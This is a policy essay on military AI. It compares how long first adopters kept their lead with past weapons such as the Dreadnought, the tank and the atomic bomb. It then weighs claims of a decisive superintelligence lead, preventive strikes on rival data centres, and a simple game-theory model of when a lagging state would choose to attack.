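The wording rules out handing the launch decision to a model like those that threatened cities in Kenneth Payne's simulated crises, but it allows a government to use AI to detect launches, rank the possible responses or summarise the situation for a president with ten minutes to act. The American phrase about "informing" a decision is the most restrictive, since it seems to require a person between the warning computer and the president, but that person may simply pass on what the computer reports. Promises about launch decisions also don't stop a navy from using AI to hunt for another country's submarines.

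In spring 2026 Horowitz proposed a wider agreement under which countries could use AI for early warning and surveillance but would keep a person in the loop for every launch. This would rule out automatic triggers, such as Blair believed Perimeter to be. The agreement would be more credible if governments also explained how their procedures guard against false alarms. The Soviet Union never tried to tell the United States that its procedures emphasised waiting, so American officials could not take that into account.

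## How long the first adopter's lead lasts, from HMS Dreadnought to advanced AI

A country whose software could find every hidden missile launcher would threaten its rivals only until they copied the software or hid their launchers better. The danger from military AI therefore depends partly on how long the first adopter stays ahead. Three earlier inventions had a clear first adopter, and historians can date each lead closely. The tank has two rows because Britain fielded it first but Germany used it to much greater effect.

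| Invention | First adopter | First rival to match it | Length of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship with only big guns | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | Just under three years |
| Tank | Britain, September 1916 | Germany, March 1918 | 18 months |
| Fast attacks combining tanks, aircraft and radio | Germany, May 1940 | Soviet Union, November 1942 | Two and a half years |
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | Four years |

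### Battleships, tanks and the bomb

HMS *Dreadnought* carried ten 12-inch guns when most battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. An Italian naval engineer, Vittorio Cuniberti, had already described such a ship in print in 1903, and the US Congress authorised two in 1905. Germany commissioned its first in 1909 but did not finish widening the Kiel Canal to fit the larger ships until 1914.

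The new design made Britain's large fleet of older battleships much less valuable, so Britain and Germany started again almost level. Britain stayed ahead because it built more. In August 1914, when war began, it had about 20 battleships of the new type and Germany had about 13. That margin kept the German fleet in port for most of the war and protected the British blockade. The two fleets' only major battle, at Jutland in 1916, was indecisive. *Dreadnought* missed it, and the ship's one notable success in the war was ramming a submarine.

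Britain first used tanks on the Somme on 15 September 1916. Only about three dozen reached the starting line, and many broke down. German troops soon countered them by widening trenches, firing armour-piercing bullets and bringing field guns forward, long before Germany had tanks of its own. Germany built only about 20 during the war. At Amiens in August 1918, Britain attacked with more than 400 tanks and broke through on the first day, but four days later only six were fit to fight.

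Britain then experimented with a fully mechanised force in the 1920s and disbanded it within two years. In May 1940 Germany attacked in the west with about 2,400 tanks against roughly 4,000 Allied tanks. Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that both sides also had lorries, radios and aircraft. The Germans defeated France in six weeks by using all of these together in fast, deep attacks, a method known as blitzkrieg.

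The German plan could easily have failed. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, calls it a gamble, because French and British generals could have cut off and encircled the advancing army if they had noticed sooner that the main attack was coming through the Ardennes. Even after the plan succeeded, Britain fought on behind the Channel. By November 1942 the Red Army was using massed armour well enough to surround a German army at Stalingrad.

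The American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than Washington expected. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviet Union the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and Soviet scientists copied it closely. Three weeks after the first Soviet test, a CIA paper still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

The American nuclear monopoly also gave the United States only a limited advantage. It had about nine bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948 despite the monopoly, and the American bombers that flew to Britain in response could not carry atomic weapons. The bomb may have discouraged him from shooting at the aircraft that supplied the city. But the United States still did not get its way in eastern Europe or in China, where the Communists won the civil war in 1949.

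None of these leads lasted much more than four years. Leads in numbers lasted longer, including Britain's in battleships and the United States' in nuclear weapons after 1949.

### Copying a weapon and learning to use it

Horowitz argues that a lead lasts longer when followers must spend more and reorganise more to catch up. Commercial demand lowers the price of catching up. Merchants as well as armies wanted railways, so they spread across the world in the 19th century and no army could keep the advantage to itself. Stealth aircraft have no civilian market. The United States had one in service in 1983, and China did not until 2017. Horowitz considers stealth an outlier, the hardest military technology to copy in centuries, so it is a poor guide to AI, which comes mostly from private companies.

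In 2018 he thought the first adopter's lead in military AI could be short or long, depending on the application. Software that finds vehicles in drone footage resembles software that sorts holiday photographs, and should spread quickly. A program that runs a whole battle has no close civilian counterpart and might give its owner a longer lead. Since then, military AI has mostly drawn on commercial technology, and even Maven's language models came from private companies.

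An armed force also has to absorb a technology, as the British navy's slow start with aircraft carriers showed. Horowitz points out that every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph by the middle of the 19th century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and direct an army quickly. The Soviet navy tried for decades to operate aircraft carriers as the Americans did, and failed. Leading armed forces have particular trouble adopting new technology because they see little reason to change. The US Navy's X-47B drone could take off from a carrier and land on one by itself, but the navy chose to fund a refuelling drone instead of an armed successor.

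*Engines of Power* (Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, 2021) disputes the idea that commercial technology narrows the gap between armed forces. It compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and pays off fully only when other things change around it. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The big gains came after they rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor.

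Armed forces took just as long to adapt. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had wireless sets by 1900 but only a patchy global network in 1914, and Germany did not equip its whole air force with radios until 1938. The US Navy needed about 15 years to adopt radio fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

Ding and Dafoe argue that a country needs a strong civilian industry to get through this process, so laggards may stay behind. Russia was the first country to jam enemy radio in combat, in 1904. But at Tannenberg in 1914 its army had so few telephones and so little skill with codes that the Germans could learn its marching orders, and they took about 100,000 prisoners. Russian firms bought transformers and measuring instruments abroad and could not make their own when the war cut off supplies. Russia's electricity production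 per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Russia did much better with submarines, which required a narrower set of skills, so general backwardness doesn't explain the whole gap.

On this reasoning, a country with a weak software industry could trail in military AI for decades, while China has a good chance of keeping pace with the United States. Ding and Dafoe accept that one case proves little in general. The delay could also be shorter for AI than for electricity, because AI can write much of the software that connects it to older equipment. But it can't retrain officers or persuade them to give up authority, the problems that delayed the US Navy by 15 years.

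Both accounts can be right, because a finished program can spread in weeks while the habits and supporting industry that make it useful spread much more slowly. In Ukraine, leads in drones have likewise been shorter than leads in the software that connects a whole army.

### AI that speeds up its own development

Some people expect a lead in advanced AI to be unlike any of these, because the technology could help its owner to improve it. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, name this view the dominance doctrine. They set out the reasoning of its supporters roughly as follows:

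1. AI systems become able to do most or all of the research that improves AI.
2. Progress then accelerates, because human researchers no longer limit it, and a small lead grows until nobody can catch up.
3. The leader uses its AI to invent weapons, break into enemy networks and automate factories.
4. It can then disable its rivals' defences cheaply, shut down their AI programmes and make its position permanent.

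Someone who reached step 4 would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose their will on all rivals and keep doing so. This claim is much stronger than the one in the American AI strategy, which requires only an ordinary but lasting lead.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case for the doctrine in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He starts from the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition had, by his estimate, a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had tens of thousands of dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, could be as decisive. If progress became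 very fast, a few months might be enough.

The comparison depends on how much superintelligence would speed up military progress. If it squeezed a century of progress into a decade, each year of lead would equal ten ordinary years, so a lead of two or three years would match the gap of 1991. A four-month lead would equal only a little over three ordinary years. For it to equal 20, progress would have to run 60 times faster than normal.

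Step 2 also needs care, because a follower that goes through the same stages at the same pace stays the same number of months behind. Suppose both sides' AI doubles in ability every six months and the follower is four months late. The leader's AI is then about 1.6 times as capable. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same delay makes the leader's AI 16 times as capable. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a single scale for AI ability. Acceleration can therefore make a small delay matter much more, but the follower still reaches the same level four months later. To make the lead permanent, the leader has to use it before then.

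Aschenbrenner suggests that advanced AI might, for example, produce mouse-sized drones that sabotage nuclear weapons, better ways to detect submarines, and thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Software could help with design in four months, but building a new class of interceptor in large numbers would also take factories, materials and testing, unless robots had already transformed industry. A cyberattack needs none of these, so it is probably the most plausible way to use a short lead.

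### Is a few months' lead enough?

A new level of AI may not beat everything below it. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of AI. An army with level 30 might overwhelm one with level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one with level 29. Diminishing returns would also help followers if each step forward costs the leader more than it costs others to repeat it.

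A follower can also catch up by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which AI companies reach about level 2 or 3, while keeping out a determined great power takes level 5. A follower that copied the trained model would close the gap at once if it had the computers to run the model and the people to improve it. Aschenbrenner agrees that such theft was easy in 2024 and treats it as a reason to lock down the laboratories. He also expected China to compete by building, since in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

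Followers can now get much of the technology without stealing it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading closed models by only months, and the best of them are Chinese. An armed force that wants a capable model to sort intelligence or write code therefore doesn't have to wait long, and no first adopter can keep the basic technology to itself. The technology is spreading much faster than any of the earlier inventions in the table did.

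The gap understates the possible lead because the top companies have stronger models that they have not released, and because followers can train their own models on the answers from a leader's public model. If the leader stopped selling access, the gap might widen. A government that wanted a decisive lead would probably end those sales, even though the revenue pays for the next model.

Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that even a real lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI) would decide wars between great powers. His argument concerns both intelligence and speed.

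Intelligence helps less against an opponent who acts unpredictably. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors still loses a third of the rounds to someone who chooses at random, and war has many similar situations. An AI might find the best gamble available to the Germans in 1940, but it would still be a gamble. It might find the way through prepared defences with the fewest losses, and those losses could still be very heavy. It might also have blind spots that an enemy would look for. Weisiger thinks an AI has the best chance of far outperforming people in cyberattack, but even there it has no reliable way into a system with no connection to outside networks.

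Speed gives an advantage until the enemy responds. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, like the drones in Ukraine, which were met with jammers and nets. The leader then has to keep replacing what it loses, so factory output limits its pace. Weisiger also thinks that a government would not risk a disarming strike while a single surviving nuclear weapon could do intolerable damage. He adds that military victory doesn't guarantee political success, and that the United States failed to impose the governments it wanted in Iraq and Afghanistan despite its ample military power.

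Weisiger's argument works best for a modest lead. He accepts that unprepared armies should not fight modern ones in open battle, as Iraq showed, and under the dominance doctrine every rival would soon be as outmatched as Iraq was. Whether rivals could still develop counter-measures in time depends on how fast AI can turn research into weapons, and no historical case settles that. The Gulf War doesn't fully support Aschenbrenner either, because the coalition won the battles quickly but stopped short of Baghdad, and Saddam Hussein ruled for another 12 years.

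Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a decisive advantage requires a government to stay in control of its AI. The rapid, self-accelerating progress that would create the largest lead would also leave the least time to check that the systems do what their owners intend. In the 2018 article, Horowitz thought it unlikely that one country could get far enough ahead in AGI to lock in its advantage before others caught up.

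### Attacking before the rival gets ahead

A rival might not wait to find out who is right. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to disable each other's most dangerous AI projects. In their account, a state that saw a rival approaching a "strategic monopoly" could secretly sabotage the project, attack it openly over computer networks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If every government expected this, none would try to race ahead. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction.

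Preventive attacks on the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes were also discussed, and in 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow about acting together against China, which tested its first bomb the next year. More than half a century earlier, Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, had suggested to King Edward VII that Britain sink the German fleet in harbour before it grew too strong. The king reportedly told him he must be mad. But German officials took the danger seriously, and in 1907 a rumour that Fisher was on his way caused a panic in Kiel.

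An example with invented numbers shows when a preventive attack could make sense to a government that cares only about its own share of a disputed prize. Suppose the whole prize is worth 1. The laggard would win a war today with probability 0.5, but with probability 0.2 once its rival's AI lead takes effect. War reduces the laggard's payoff by 0.15 and the rival's by 0.1.

War now is worth 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 to the laggard. If the laggard waits, its rival could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.70 by fighting, so the rival will never leave it more than 0.30 in a deal. Since 0.35 is more than 0.30, the laggard attacks.

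| | Large shift | Smaller shift |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard's chance of winning today | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Laggard's chance of winning later | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Value of war now to the laggard | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Value of war later to the rival | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Best deal the laggard can get later | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Laggard's choice | Attack | Wait |

In general, the laggard attacks when its chance of winning will fall by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Here those costs total 0.25, so the laggard attacks if its chance will fall by 0.3 but not if it will fall by 0.15.

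Both sides would have preferred a bargain. If the rival promised the laggard 0.40 after the shift, the laggard would get more than the 0.35 it expects from war, and the rival would keep 0.60 instead of the 0.40 it expects from fighting today. But once the rival is strong, it can offer 0.30 and leave the laggard to accept or fight, so the laggard has no reason to believe the promise. Two governments could therefore go to war even with full and accurate information about each other.

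The example simplifies a great deal:

- It counts only the final settlement. A rival that made large concessions today, while the laggard still had bargaining power, might buy peace.
- It gives the laggard the best deal the rival could ever accept. If they split the difference instead, the laggard would get 0.175, and the case for attacking would be stronger.
- It assumes that a war stops the shift for good. An attack that wrecked some data centres and delayed the programme by a year would be worth much less.
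- It keeps the costs of war low. If war cost each side 0.6, as it might with nuclear weapons, an attack now would be worth −0.10 to the laggard, and it would wait.
- It treats the future as certain.

The last assumption matters most, because nobody knows whether a decisive AI lead is possible. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a rival may doubt that such an advantage can exist, that the United States is on track to get it, or that it would use the advantage to threaten the rival's survival. If the laggard thinks the large shift and no change are equally likely, it can expect 0.30 if the shift happens and 0.60 if nothing changes, an average of 0.45, so it waits. It would attack only if it were more than 83% sure of the shift, or more than 42% sure under the less generous deals in which the two sides split the difference.

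Patell and Guest think the United States could lower that fear by committing itself not to use advanced AI to destroy other states. But they think the gain from breaking such a promise might be far larger than any penalty, and a later president might want different things. Public pledges are therefore weak on their own, though they may be enough for a rival that was already unsure.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) is the newest assessment of the risk that a state will attack a rival's AI programme. It gives reasons for both calm and worry. Leaders tend to treat superintelligence as science fiction, they can't be sure an attack would end the rival's programme, and the two countries furthest ahead in AI both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might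 do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China already claims it.

The record of preventive attacks fits reasonably well with the rule that states are less likely to attack when they expect severe retaliation. Israel could bomb Iraq's reactor in 1981 without facing retaliation that threatened its existence. Kennedy's successors did not attack China, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly, when the Red Army could probably have overrun much of western Europe in response.

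Sabotage takes fewer resources than war, so governments might try it more readily. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would stay limited. As AI companies improve their security, secret sabotage may stop working and leave missile strikes as the only option. One side might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that the most advanced AI was being trained there. They also note that better algorithms and chips would keep AI improving after the largest data centres were destroyed, so the threat of attack could slow progress but not stop it for good. Governments that don't believe AI can give a decisive advantage have no reason to expect an attack, so the threat may fail to restrain the states that most need a warning.

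### Governments that act on the belief

Weisiger concludes that military AI will destabilise politics only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it. Some leaders already talk as if they believe them. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

American policy follows the same line, at least on the speed of adoption. The Pentagon calls its January 2026 strategy "AI-first". A few days after releasing it, Hegseth gave a speech at a SpaceX site in Texas in which he praised Elon Musk's way of working and told his audience to "accelerate like hell", according to the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*. Trump has since said he is creating an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force, and the Pentagon is setting up its Autonomous Warfare Command.

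China's government set out to build a "first mover advantage" in AI in its 2017 national plan. Its armed forces expect AI to transform warfare, as machines and then information networks did earlier. They call this "intelligentised" warfare, with AI used throughout weapons, intelligence and command. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. Ding and Dafoe cite the analyst Elsa Kania's observation that Chinese planners look for "trump card" weapons that could offset American strengths. They think this focus on single weapons misses the slower gains across a whole force. The same criticism applies to much American writing.

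These programmes show that both governments believe adopting military AI early brings an advantage. They are weaker evidence that either government expects superintelligence to lead to world domination. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear set on racing to build superintelligence, and they worry that American talk of a race could change that.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a small game to show how much depends on this. Supporters of racing think a country does best if it races alone (4 points), next best if both countries hold back (3), worse if both race (2) and worst if only its rival races (0). Racing is then better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing alone to 3, because a decisive lead is doubtful, and the value of a mutual race to 1, because it is dangerous. Racing now scores the same as holding back if the rival holds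 back (3), but still scores higher if the rival races (1 instead of 0). Their case for restraint therefore also depends on their claim that a country's own racing makes its rival more likely to race.

The preventive-war example suggests that building strength now makes a laggard less likely to attack, while advertising future strength makes it more likely to. If American forces already in the Pacific cut the laggard's chance of winning today from 0.5 to 0.4, its chance falls by only 0.2 when the AI lead arrives. That is less than the combined costs of war, so it waits. A speech about future dominance lowers the laggard's expected chance of winning later without changing its chance today. One new command is far too small a change to start a war by itself. But a government that tells its rivals for years that the winner of the AI race takes everything gives them a reason to fight before the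 race is over, even if the claim is false.
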